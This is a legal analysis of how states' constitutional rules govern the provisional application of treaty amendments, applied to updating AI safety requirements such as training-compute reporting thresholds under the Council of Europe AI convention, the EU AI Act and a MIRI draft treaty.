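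Guideline 11 covers cases where a government agreed to provisional application without the power to do so under national law. The state can treat its consent as invalid only if the violation was manifest and concerned a fundamentally important rule on the power to agree. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice.

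Article 46 of the Vienna Convention sets the test, which is hard to meet. In a case the International Court of Justice decided in 2002, Nigeria argued that a maritime boundary declaration did not bind it, because its head of state had signed without the approval its constitution required. The Court accepted that rules on the authority to sign treaties are fundamentally important. But it held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicized it, and that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional developments.

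A government that fails to consult a parliamentary committee would therefore probably still bind its state. A state would have a stronger case that it was not bound if its constitution prohibited provisional application and it had told other governments so. When the Constitutional Court of Colombia (1998) reviewed a convention on treaty law, it described prior approval by Congress and constitutional review by the Court as a fundamental rule on the power to make treaties. But it thought Colombia could hardly rely on that rule later if it ratified the convention without making clear that the government could not bind the country alone.

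A safer course, set out in Guideline 12, is to agree on the limits in advance. They can be substantive, such as an exception for conflicting statutes, or procedural, such as waiting for a vote in parliament. They do not need a separate agreement, but the text has to make them clear enough. Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland have free trade agreements under which a state may apply the treaty provisionally "if its constitutional requirements permit". A government that doubts its powers should ask for wording like this before it agrees.

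An opt-in has much the same effect. Bulgaria proposed one for the 2018 protocol amending the Council of Europe's data protection convention, and three states had used it by April 2020, according to the United Nations' *Information concerning the practice of States*.

### How national rules compare

The International Law Commission did not compare national laws. About 20 states had described their practice to it when Gómez-Robledo presented his third report. According to the Commission's record, he noted that the practice was not uniform but thought a comparative study unnecessary. That was reasonable for a guide to international law, but negotiators who want an amendment to apply early need to know which governments can agree to that.

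According to Gómez-Robledo, a 2001 study by the Council of Europe and the British Institute of International and Comparative Law divided the Council's members and observers into states that generally allow provisional application, states that allow it under certain conditions, and states that prohibit it. Only five prohibited it. None of the governments that had written to the Commission by June 2016 reported a ban, though governments that never use provisional application may have seen less reason to write. In October 2016, Brazil told the UN General Assembly that its constitution ruled out the provisional application of any treaty.

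The United Nations' *Materials on the Provisional Application of Treaties* (2023) contains statements from about 50 states describing their own law. Some are only a few sentences long.

Even states that allow provisional application use it sparingly. Serbia reported that only 3 of the 468 treaties it had signed in four years provided for it. About 3 per cent of treaties registered with the UN since 1945 have been applied provisionally, according to a count by the legal scholar Albane Geslin that the United Nations cites.

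### Governments that can agree without a vote in parliament

Belarus has some of the most permissive rules. Its 2008 law on treaties does not exclude any kind of treaty from provisional application. A ministry normally sends its proposal to the Council of Ministers at least a month before the negotiation or signing, or ten working days before in exceptional cases. The president decides by edict if the treaty's rules differ from existing legislation, and the Council of Ministers decides in most other cases. State bodies must then carry out the treaty as if it were in force, and the government must publish it. A new or changed duty for companies could therefore start within weeks.

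In the United Kingdom, the government makes treaties under powers inherited from the Crown. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires it to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification repeatedly. But the Act does not cover provisional application, so the government can agree to apply a treaty before the 21 days are over.

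The United Kingdom's recent treaties often refer to domestic procedures. Its 2021 free trade agreement with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway makes provisional application subject to each party's "internal requirements and procedures". Under its agreement with Kenya, provisional application starts after both sides have given notice that they have completed their procedures.

Amending a treaty is almost as hard as making a new one, because the 2010 Act also covers decisions that amend a treaty. An amendment can still be applied early. When Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands amended their agreement on Channel Tunnel rail traffic, they let each state declare at signature that it would provisionally apply all or some of the changes. The British government would mainly have difficulty with companies, because a treaty does not change British law until Parliament legislates. Ministers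 could promise to test every model above a new training-compute threshold, but they would need a statute to make developers cooperate.

Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council, which represents the member states' governments, authorize an agreement's signature and, "if necessary", its provisional application. The European Parliament must consent before the EU concludes most major agreements, but it has no vote on provisional application. The other institutions must keep it informed.

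The Council has often waited for Parliament's consent anyway. Parliament approved the trade agreement with Canada (CETA) in February 2017, and provisional application began that September. There was no time to wait with the British trade agreement, which both sides began to apply on 1 January 2021, before Parliament consented in late April.

The most recent major dispute concerns the trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Argentina and Brazil. In January 2026, four days after the signing, Parliament voted by 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was compatible with the EU treaties. This postponed Parliament's vote on consent. The next month, the European Commission announced that it would apply the agreement provisionally anyway. Article 218(5) gives Parliament no veto over provisional application, so the earlier practice of waiting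 for its consent depended on the other institutions choosing to follow it.

Many EU agreements are "mixed", meaning they cover some matters within the EU's powers and others within those of its member states. The Council usually authorizes provisional application only for the EU's part. CETA has applied this way since 2017 because several national parliaments have still not ratified it. An AI treaty could well be mixed, since the EU regulates the market for AI products but member states remain responsible for national security.

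The EU can approve some amendments more easily than new treaties. Under Article 218(7), the Council can authorize its negotiator in advance to approve changes that an agreement allows to be made by a simplified procedure or by a joint body. But new duties for companies would normally still require EU legislation, over which Parliament and the Council usually have equal say.

**The United States.** The President needs the support of two thirds of the senators present to ratify what the US Constitution calls a treaty, but can make other binding international agreements without that vote. The State Department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of its staff manual, lists three possible legal bases for such agreements: an earlier treaty that the Senate has approved, an act of Congress, and the President's own constitutional powers. A promise to apply an amendment provisionally is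 a binding agreement, so it presumably needs one of these bases too.

The President's own powers would be a weak basis for AI rules. An agreement that rests on them must not conflict with legislation. The department also considers whether the agreement would affect state laws and whether it could take effect without a new act of Congress. If an agreement is likely to require major new regulations, officials must first consult the White House budget office. The seabed agreement raised few of these problems because it required little domestic action.

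An amendment can be much easier to apply provisionally than a new treaty if the Senate has already approved a clause allowing it. For example, if the Senate consents to an AI treaty that expressly allows the provisional application of later amendments, the President could rely on that treaty for each amendment. Senators might, however, make their consent conditional on seeing every amendment first.

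The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 1996 that Congress can also pass a statute authorizing the President to change US obligations under an existing treaty through an executive agreement with the treaty partners. A statute needs majorities in both houses, which may be easier to get than a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

Neither route necessarily binds companies. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that many treaties and executive agreements contain provisions that courts cannot enforce until Congress passes implementing legislation. A testing requirement would probably need such legislation, unless a regulator already had the power to impose it.

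### Governments that need matching law or prior consent

Germany's constitution requires an act of parliament for treaties on matters of federal legislation. Treaties must also become part of national law before they take effect within the country. According to the United Nations, the government told the General Assembly in 2021 that it can therefore agree to provisional application only if national law already conforms to the treaty or the legislature first changes that law. It had said in 2012 that the same might be true if the treaty required money that parliament had to approve.

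The German government treats provisional application as an exception for urgent matters, relevant mainly to multilateral treaties. However, GPIL's *Germany's position and practice on provisional application of treaties* (2021), a survey hosted by the University of Bonn, counts provisional application in about 51 bilateral agreements since 1949 and only 19 multilateral ones.

Amendments generally follow the same rules as new treaties. But when the German parliament approves a treaty, it can authorize ministers to bring later technical changes into effect by regulation. If it did this for an AI treaty, the government could lower a training-compute threshold fairly quickly. Without that authorization, the government would have to take the amendment to parliament first, as it did with the London Protocol.

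Under a similar rule, Canada's government agrees to provisional application only after it has signed the treaty and any implementing legislation the treaty needs is in force. For CETA, Canada's trade agreement with the EU, parliament passed an implementing act and the government completed the regulatory changes before provisional application began on 21 September 2017. Canada does not describe any easier procedure for amendments.

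Some other governments wait for parliament even when the treaty may not require a change in the law. Austria's constitution has no rule on provisional application. After joining the EU in 1995, Austria accepted the EU's practice, but it applies such treaties only once its own parliament has approved them. If a treaty does not allow for this delay, Austria declares that it will start applying the treaty later. In Belgium, a provisionally applied treaty has no effect in national law until the competent parliaments have consented. Botswana has never applied a treaty provisionally and would follow the same procedure for doing so as for joining a treaty.

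Australia generally does not apply treaties provisionally, with exceptions such as air services agreements. Parliament reviews a treaty before ratification, and the government said in 2012 that binding the country earlier "does not sit comfortably" with that review. If a matter is urgent, Australia may exchange political promises with its treaty partner instead.

These rules help explain why Belgium and Australia did not apply the London Protocol's export amendment before accepting it. If most parties to an AI treaty had such rules, an amendment could apply "at once" only in countries whose parliaments had prepared for it.

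The Dutch government may agree to provisional application only if the interests of the state require it and the treaty does not conflict with the constitution.

### Deadlines for going to parliament

Swiss and Russian law let the government start first but require it to go to parliament soon afterwards.

When a treaty needs parliament's approval, Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, can apply it provisionally only if important Swiss interests and particular urgency require this. The Council must first consult the responsible committees of both chambers, and it cannot go ahead if both object. Provisional application ends after six months unless the Council has submitted the treaty to parliament by then. The urgency condition may be another reason Switzerland refused to apply the Energy Charter amendments in 2025.

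Switzerland's Federal Council can conclude treaties of limited scope by itself, including many that deal with technical details or carry out an earlier treaty. A small amendment might therefore need no parliamentary approval, but one that imposed a costly new duty on companies would hardly count as limited in scope. Treaty provisions that are precise enough can apply directly in Swiss law, though enforcing such a duty with penalties would probably require a statute.

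Russia's 1995 law on treaties, which the Yukos tribunal relied on, also sets a deadline for provisionally applied treaties that require ratification. The government must submit them to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, within six months of the start of provisional application, unless parliament extends the deadline.

Russia's Constitutional Court added another condition in March 2012. A man named Ushakov had challenged the use of a customs agreement with Belarus and Kazakhstan that Russia was applying provisionally but had not officially published. The Court upheld provisional application in general but ruled that the authorities could not enforce a provisionally applied treaty that affects people's rights and duties unless the state had officially published it.

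The ruling implies that a published treaty can bind individuals and companies in Russia before ratification, without a separate statute, though the treaty probably could not override a conflicting federal law. Russia could therefore apply an AI amendment to its developers faster than Germany or Canada could, if the amendment was precise enough for officials to enforce. The law makes no general exception for amendments, so they face the same six-month deadline.

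### China

China is not among the states in the United Nations' 2023 collection, and its 1990 law on treaty procedure does not mention provisional application. Under that law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, ratifies important treaties, including those that conflict with existing Chinese laws. The State Council, China's government, approves many of the others. Regulations in force since January 2023 set out in more detail how ministries prepare treaties and submit them for approval.

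China's 1990 law does not mention provisional application, but that does not seem to amount to a ban. China signed the seabed agreement in July 1994 and did not opt out, so it applied the agreement provisionally before ratifying it in 1996. This is limited evidence, because the agreement imposed few duties within China.

An amendment has no special advantage, since China's 1990 law applies the same procedure to amending a treaty as to concluding one. But China might find it fairly easy to bind companies, because the State Council and its ministries can issue binding regulations without a legislative vote, as long as the regulations do not conflict with a law. Other governments would find it harder to tell which body had authorized the promise and whether it needed further approval. They could ask China to confirm in writing that it had completed the necessary procedures, as Canada already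 does for its partners.

### States that rule it out

Brazil is the clearest example of a state whose government cannot agree to apply a treaty provisionally. Its constitution generally requires Congress to approve treaties that create binding obligations. When Congress approved the Vienna Convention, it objected to Article 25, so Brazil ratified the Convention in 2009 with a reservation to that article. Brazil also considers that Guideline 10 does not apply to it, because it does not apply treaties provisionally.

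When the Brazilian Congress approves a treaty, it usually states that any later revision also needs its approval. A company in Brazil would therefore have no duties under an AI amendment until Congress approved the amendment and the government ratified it, unless Brazil adopted the same rules in its own legislation.

However, Brazil does not object if other states provisionally apply a treaty towards it, and in 2021 it gave EU members as an example. Under an AI amendment, the other states might then send Brazil their test results and get none back, unless the text contained a rule on reciprocity.

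Four other Latin American states have reservations to Article 25, and the texts published by the United Nations vary in strength. Costa Rica states that its constitution does not permit provisional application. Guatemala excludes the article where it conflicts with its constitution. Peru accepts the article subject to its treaty approval procedures. Colombia states in its reservation that its constitution does not recognize provisional application, which was true when it ratified the Convention in 1985 but is no longer entirely true. Cameroon and Uruguay raised constitutional objections at the Vienna conference but later joined the Convention without such a reservation.

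Latin American governments used to be less reluctant to apply treaties provisionally. Canada's trade agreements with Brazil and Chile in 1941 and with Mexico in 1946 provided for provisional application, as did its 1955 air services agreement with Peru.

Austria, Denmark and Finland objected to Guatemala's reservation, and the Netherlands objected to Peru's. Finland complained that general references to national law do not specify how far a state departs from the Convention. This is a fair criticism of reservations to most treaty rules, but it matters less for Article 25, because no state has to agree to provisional application. The reservations also give other governments public notice of a constitutional obstacle. If a Costa Rican minister agreed to provisional application by mistake, Costa Rica would have a better argument under Guideline 11 than a state that had never mentioned its constitutional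 ban.

Article 224 of Colombia's 1991 constitution introduced a narrow exception that lets the president provisionally apply a treaty if it is economic or commercial, was agreed within an international organization, and provides for provisional application. The president must send the treaty to Congress as soon as provisional application begins, and must suspend application if Congress rejects the treaty.

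Colombia's Constitutional Court has treated the condition about international organizations flexibly. The EU negotiated its trade agreement with Colombia directly, not within an organization, but the Colombian government argued that the agreement built on World Trade Organization rules. In reasoning reproduced by the United Nations, the court said that Congress had already approved the organization's purposes, so applying a treaty that carried them out involved less risk. Colombia was still cautious in practice and had Congress approve the agreement before provisional application began on 1 August 2013, though the court had not yet completed its review.

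An AI safety amendment would probably fail the condition that the treaty be economic or commercial. It would affect companies, but its purpose would be to prevent harm, and the Colombian government thinks the exception should be read as narrowly as possible. In a 1994 ruling, the court held that if a treaty on another subject contains a clause on provisional application, Colombia's negotiator has to make a reservation. An automatic clause that states can't opt out of could therefore keep Colombia from joining the treaty.

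### Whether governments use it to get round parliament

Critics object that provisional application lets a government commit its country before parliament votes. By then, officials have set up new procedures and companies have spent money on complying. Rejecting the treaty means undoing an arrangement already in operation, which is much harder than declining to start one. The Mercosur dispute strengthened this complaint because the European Commission went ahead after the European Parliament had formally questioned the agreement's legality.

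The UN's handbook on the final clauses of treaties describes provisional application after entry into force as an option for a state that wants to give effect to a treaty "without incurring the legal commitments under it". This is hard to reconcile with Guideline 6, under which provisional application is binding. It also makes provisional application sound like a way to benefit from a treaty without going through the procedures for accepting it.

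Requiring parliament to vote first, as Austria does, fully answers the objection but loses most of the speed of provisional application. Deadlines such as Switzerland's and Russia's are a compromise. They require the government to submit the treaty to parliament within six months but set no date for parliament's decision, so a treaty can be applied provisionally for years while a committee delays it. Colombia's rule is better in one respect, since rejection by Congress has a definite legal effect.

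Courts can also set conditions. In October 2016 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop the government from agreeing to the provisional application of CETA, provided that it covered only matters within the EU's powers and that Germany could end it unilaterally. The second condition reflects the same concern as the exit in Article 25.

The requirement that national law already match the treaty is probably the best safeguard for rules about companies. Under the German and Canadian approach, a government can promise only what the legislature has already given it the power to carry out. Parliament may not have approved the particular amendment, but it has decided how far ministers can go without asking it again. This safeguard works less well for duties that need no legislation, such as sharing information between governments or paying for a new inspectorate, where a deadline or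 a committee's veto would be more useful.

Political promises, which Australia uses as an alternative to provisional application, may also get less scrutiny. They avoid binding the country before parliament has reviewed the treaty, but a government can usually make them without consulting parliament. A parliament worried about losing control might do better to allow provisional application under strict conditions than to leave ministers with only informal pledges.

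The table compares the main systems. The last column assumes that no regulator already has the power to impose the new duty.

| State or union | Who can agree to provisional application | Main safeguard | Is an amendment easier than a new treaty? | Can it bind companies without new legislation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | President or Council of Ministers | Publication | No special rule needed | Yes, by presidential edict |
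| United Kingdom | Government | Parliament can block ratification | Not generally | No |
| European Union | Council, for matters within the EU's powers | Parliament's consent before final conclusion | Yes, if the Council authorizes simplified changes | Normally no |
| United States | President, on the basis of a treaty, a statute or the President's own powers | Existing legislation, and the Senate or Congress | Yes, if the Senate or Congress has authorized it | Normally no |
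| Germany | Government, once national law conforms | Legislation first | Yes, if parliament has let ministers make technical changes | No |
| Canada | Government, after any implementing legislation is in force | Legislation first | Apparently not | No |
| Switzerland | Federal Council, in urgent cases | Committee veto and six-month deadline | Yes, if its scope is limited | Possibly, if the provision is precise enough |
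| Russia | The authority that decides on signature | Six-month deadline and official publication | No | Probably, if it does not conflict with a federal law |
| China | Unclear | Approval by the State Council or the legislature | No | Probably, through government regulations |
| Colombia | President, for economic or commercial treaties only | Immediate submission to Congress | No | Probably not for AI safety rules |
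| Brazil | Nobody | Prior approval by Congress | No | No |

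## Applying updated AI safety requirements before formal acceptance

Constitutional limits on provisional application matter most for amendments that create duties for companies, as updates to AI safety requirements usually would. Governments could probably start some of the work within weeks, such as sharing what they already know about new models. Inspections, penalties and limits on training would need new legislation in most countries. The Council of Europe's convention on AI was still not in force in late October 2026, so any account of how provisional application would work for AI is largely inferred from treaties on other subjects.

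### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, whose members concluded the Madrid Agreement on Protocol 14, opened its AI convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Twenty states and the European Union had signed it by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch database showed no other ratification by October.

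The final text published by the Council of Europe requires five signatories, including at least three of the Council's member states, to ratify the convention before it can enter into force. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so the convention needs at least four more ratifications, followed by a waiting period of three to four months.

The convention's safety duties are general. For example, under Article 16 parties must require testing "where appropriate" before an AI system's first use and after significant changes to it, but the article sets no training-compute threshold. Article 22 lets any party protect people more than the convention requires, so a government can tighten its own testing rules without waiting for the other parties. The parties would need an amendment or a separate agreement only if they wanted to bind themselves to a specific common rule.

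An amendment to this convention could take a very long time to enter into force. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the Council's member states, has to approve the text after hearing the opinion of the convention's parties. The amendment then enters into force thirty days after every party has accepted it, so one slow parliament can delay it for everyone. Russia alone delayed Protocol 14, which had the same requirement.

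The AI convention's final clauses do not mention provisional application, but Article 25 of the Vienna Convention would let the parties agree on it separately. The Madrid Agreement is an obvious model, but the parties would have to adapt it so that the several signatories outside the Council of Europe, including Canada and the United States, could join.

### The late-2026 calls for a global framework

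On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

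The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common methods of evaluating their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech he asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons but spoke only of a framework for AI risks in general.

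Governments can update a non-binding framework by a political decision, so they do not need provisional application for one. If they choose a treaty, they should agree in the original text on how to keep its requirements current, while every government still has a reason to compromise.

### A draft with a thirty-day emergency change

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, draft a treaty with a much faster procedure. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Parties would have to report runs above 10^22 FLOP in advance, and inspectors would have to approve them.

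An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body under the council, led by a Director-General, would propose changes to the thresholds, and either country could veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately. This emergency power would also cover the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research.

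An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Approval requires consensus, so the United States or China could end the change by withholding it. Either could probably end it sooner, because the draft also gives each Council member a general veto over the technical body's decisions.

Scher and colleagues want thresholds to be easy to change because AI training keeps becoming more efficient. The technical body would test models trained below the limit to find out whether the limit needed to be lowered.

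This procedure has a different legal basis from provisional application, although in both cases a new rule takes effect before the final decision on it. Under provisional application, each state consents to the particular amendment, usually after seeing the text. Under the MIRI draft, states would consent once, when they joined, to let someone else change the rules later. A change would then bind all of them, including those that disagreed with it, without any new declaration.

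The draft treats ordinary amendments in a similar way. The Executive Council would send a proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, but the amendment would take effect once the Council's members agreed. The Vienna Convention allows a treaty to provide for this, but it is unclear whether dozens of other governments would join a treaty that two states could amend. Parliaments that insist on approving later revisions, such as Brazil's, might also object.

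Giving the Director-General power to lower a threshold would still leave states with the problem of national law. Each state would have to stop its developers from exceeding the new threshold on the day it was lowered. It could do this only if its law already tied the national limit to the treaty's current one, or let a regulator change the national limit immediately.

### Forty parties and a lower reporting threshold

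Suppose an AI treaty requires its 40 parties to report training runs above 10^25 FLOP to the treaty's secretariat before the runs start. The meeting of the parties adopts an amendment that lowers the threshold to 10^24. The amendment needs 27 acceptances to enter into force, and it then binds only the parties that have accepted it.

The rest of the example is also invented. Thirty-six parties vote for the amendment, two vote against it and two are absent. The amendment enters into force after three years, with exactly 27 acceptances. Under the opt-in, 12 parties file declarations in the first six months. Under the opt-out, the 36 parties that voted for the amendment start applying it after six months unless they refuse, and eight refuse. When the amendment enters into force, three of the 12 parties that filed declarations under the opt-in have still not accepted it, nor have six of the 28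 that did not refuse under the opt-out.

| Procedure | Parties bound on the first day | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for acceptances | None | None | 27 |
| Opt-in | Only those that have already declared | 12 | 30, three of them provisionally |
| Opt-out | None | 28 | 33, six of them provisionally |
| Temporary change by a technical body | 40 | 40 if the governing council approved the change within thirty days, otherwise none | 40 if the approved change is still in place, otherwise none |

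The table is based on the assumptions that provisional application ends separately for each state and that governments accept the amendment equally fast under every procedure. Experience with the London Protocol neither confirms nor rules out the second assumption.

The opt-in rule looks even weaker if the parties want to exchange reports, because two states must report to each other at the lower threshold only if both apply it. Forty parties form 780 pairs. The 12 states that apply the threshold under an opt-in rule form 66 of those pairs, or about 8 per cent, while the 28 that apply it under an opt-out rule form 378, or about 48 per cent.

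The location of the developers matters more than the number of states. MIRI's *Summary* puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. Scher and colleagues give a figure of 50 to 100 for 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would therefore have brought in roughly 20 to 70 more models then, and probably more today.

Suppose the amendment would cover 50 additional training runs in its first year, with 20 in each of two leading AI states and ten across the other 38 parties. If both leading states refuse, the 28 opt-out states will report at most ten runs. If one leading state joins the opt-in, the 12 opt-in states will report at least 20. Negotiators who must choose between a leading AI state and many other participants should usually choose the leading state.

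The temporary change applies to everybody at once, but it lasts only thirty days. A developer that did not want to report a training run could postpone the run for a month and see whether the change lapsed. A treaty should specify whether the Director-General may issue the same change again. Otherwise, the Director-General could declare one thirty-day emergency after another instead of getting the council's approval.

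The parties could also combine the procedures. A technical body could lower the reporting threshold for six months while governments prepared their declarations, and the lower threshold would then apply provisionally. Six months is a long time for an unelected official to control a ban on training, but it seems acceptable for a reporting duty, which does not stop anybody from training a model.

### Duties that governments could take on at once

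A government can usually start by reporting information it already has and is allowed to disclose, such as models its own agencies train, training runs on publicly funded supercomputers, and information that companies have published. It can also name an official to receive other countries' warnings. These steps normally don't require a new law, although some constitutions would still require parliament's consent to the international commitment.

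The parties may not need an amendment to share some information. Article 25 of the Council of Europe's convention will require parties to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, on aspects of AI that could significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that emerge in research and in connection with the private sector. Once the convention is in force, the parties could agree to prioritize models above 10^24 FLOP under that article. The words "as appropriate" would still leave each government considerable freedom to withhold information.

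Confidential information from companies is harder to share. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose such information without legal authorization. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only under an arrangement that protects it adequately. Parties that want to share company reports from the first day should therefore conclude confidentiality arrangements well before they adopt an update.

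### Rules that a regulator may already change

The EU has the clearest power to change an AI threshold without ordinary legislation. Article 51 of the 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and so poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can amend the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers the legislature gave it. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three.

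The EU could therefore lower its threshold within several months of a treaty amendment. The AI Act would be the natural way to do this, because when the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through that act.

The power does not exactly match the 40-party example, though. The Commission may use it to keep the threshold in line with technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would therefore need technical evidence for the new figure, because a decision by the meeting of the parties would not be enough by itself. Lowering the threshold would also apply the full set of duties for models with systemic risk to the models newly covered. If the treaty required only reports for models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the EU would require far more of developers than the treaty.

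As a milder option, the Commission could request the technical documentation that the AI Act already requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep, which includes the amount of computation used in training. This would give the Commission much of the information it needed about models below 10^25 FLOP. But the documentation might arrive only when a model was ready for the market, whereas the amendment in the example requires a report before training starts. Some open-source models are also exempt.

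American federal law has offered a faster but less stable route. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The executive order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so the government could have lowered the threshold without new legislation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

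A future president might try to use the same law again, if Congress had kept the relevant powers in force. Other governments should be wary of relying on that. If the United States provisionally applied a reporting duty under an executive order, and a new president revoked the order, the international duty would continue until the United States properly ended it. In the meantime, the country would probably be in breach.

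Voluntary promises by companies are even less secure. In September 2026, Trump and several technology executives made an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A government could pass on information that companies volunteered under such an agreement, but it could not safely promise other states that every developer would report.

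California takes a third approach. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the new threshold in the example. The law requires the state's technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the department cannot make them itself, so the legislature would have to act before state law could support the amendment.

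A federal state that provisionally applies an update to an AI treaty might not have to make its constituent states comply. Article 33 of the Council of Europe's AI convention lets a federal state limit its obligations to those consistent with its constitutional division of powers. On matters within the constituent states' powers, the federal government may then only have to inform them of the rules and encourage them to act. If another AI treaty had a similar clause, the United States could provisionally apply an update that had little effect on developers in California. Other parties should check which level of government regulates training before they rely on such a commitment.

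### Duties that need legislation

Compulsory inspections will probably need a statute in almost every country. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and demand access to it, including its source code. The MIRI draft would go much further, placing American and Chinese inspectors on site at a training facility and requiring their written approval for a run. Few governments can let foreign officials into a private company's data centre on the basis of an unratified amendment.

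Scher and colleagues point out that Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998 to make sure American companies complied with that treaty. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act after the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol. Both laws came after ratification, so provisionally applying either treaty before then would not have given officials the powers they needed over companies.

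Penalties also depend on existing law. If the Commission lowered the AI Act's threshold, it could fine developers that ignored the resulting duties, because the legislature has already approved those fines. In a country without such a law, a developer could refuse to report without penalty.

Limits on training are the hardest requirements to apply early. The AI Act regulates models with systemic risk but does not cap the computation used to train them. A cap could also affect property rights. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might move chips into monitored facilities by using its power to take private property for public purposes. It would have to compensate the owners, and Congress would have to provide the money.

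Governments can prepare for later updates when they pass the legislation for the original treaty. A statute could let a regulator adopt the treaty's reporting threshold as it is updated, down to a minimum of, say, 10^23 FLOP. Parliament would then have to vote again only if the parties wanted a threshold below that minimum. Parliament could also set fixed limits on penalties and reserve the power to prohibit training for itself. This would not work in every country, since some constitutions restrict how far a statute can refer to rules that an international body may change.

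### Disclosures cannot be undone

Reporting is in other respects the easiest duty to start early, but a government that later stops reporting cannot take back the information it has already sent to other states. Testing rules are easier to reverse because the government can let its developers go back to the old procedure. Most earlier uses of provisional application did not carry the risk that reporting does.

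The risk depends on what the reports contain. Under the MIRI draft, a report must include all the training code and data, plus an estimate of the computation. The technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. A state that handed over a competitor's code for two months and then left would have disclosed valuable information that it could not take back.

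The draft also has safeguards that other treaties could adopt. Staff of the technical body would get supervised access to the data, with a log of who viewed it and protections against copying. They could review the material at the training facility, but inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. If a state left, the other parties would hold fewer copies of its secrets, although the inspectors would still remember what they had seen.

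A simpler solution is to share less during provisional application. An early report could give the developer's name, the starting date, and the planned computation and safety tests. The state would provide code or detailed results only after the amendment had entered into force for it. The other parties would still know that a large run was about to begin and could ask questions. Governments would also find it easier to agree to such a report before their parliaments had voted.

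The clause should state plainly that the duty to keep reports confidential continues after participation ends. This duty is difficult to enforce against an intelligence agency, so highly sensitive material should have other protections too.

### A major AI state may refuse

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 but had not ratified it two years later, and its government has since favoured self-regulation. China has not signed. Either country could easily become a party to a new treaty without taking part in a particular update.

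The consequences of applying a requirement in only some states would depend on the requirement. If 12 states exchange reports about large training runs, they learn something useful even if the United States and China do not join, and the reporting puts their developers at little disadvantage. With a limit on training, developers in the participating states would fall behind those in a state that refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

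The parties could make provisional application conditional on the participation of certain states, as the 1994 seabed agreement did for its entry into force. For example, a training limit might begin to apply only when both leading AI states had filed declarations. This would reassure a government that feared acting alone, but it would let either of those two states block the limit for everyone else. Such a condition makes sense for training limits, but applying it to reporting would mostly lose information that willing states could have shared anyway.

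A state that objects to an update has more influence under the MIRI draft than under opt-in provisional application. The United States and China, as members of the Executive Council, could each end a temporary change for every party. Under an opt-in, an objecting state could stay out, but the others could still apply the update among themselves. The MIRI procedure is therefore faster when the leading states agree, and provisional application is more useful when one of them does not.

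### How much notice to require

A notice period would make it harder for a government to withdraw just before its most important developer started a large training run, but there is little agreement about how long the period should be.

The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice to withdraw from the whole agreement. During that time, the departing state would have to place its large chip clusters under approved control abroad or permanently disable them. Otherwise, other countries would have reason to fear that it was leaving to build the systems the agreement prohibited.

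Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues for a four-month notice period for withdrawal. He considers an agreement among NATO members and China that limits the computation used for training. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to reach the limit, the members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members bound while the outsider overtook them.

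Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements Finke compared. He acknowledges that construction times could change and that reliable chip monitoring might give members earlier warning. He would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

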